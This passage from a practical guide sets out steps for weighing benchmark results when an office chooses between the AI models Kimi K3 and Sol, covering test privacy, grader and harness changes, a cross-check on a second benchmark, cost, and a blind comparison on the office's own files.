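2. **Ask who could have prepared.** AA-Briefcase is private, so Moonshot AI couldn't have trained on its questions. Practice on similar office tasks would also help with the reports.
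3. **Check the grader and the harness.** When Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade three of its benchmarks in August, most index scores moved by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. A 3-point lead on the index is therefore not much to rely on. The office should also check the time limit, because Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase.
4. **Look for a second test of another form.** On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3 had a rating of 1668, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Sol had 1748, so Sol should win about 61% of comparisons. This reverses the order on AA-Briefcase. The two models are probably close, and the office's own files would make a better tiebreaker than a third public benchmark.
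5. **Decide.** Both models cost about $2 per task on the index, so the office has little reason to switch unless it wants to run the model on its own computers. If it does, it could give both models 50 old reports to write and have someone who doesn't know which is which compare them.

A claim that Kimi K3 was as capable as Sol in general would fail at the fourth step, because Kimi K3 was months behind the leading US models on both ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which have very different forms.
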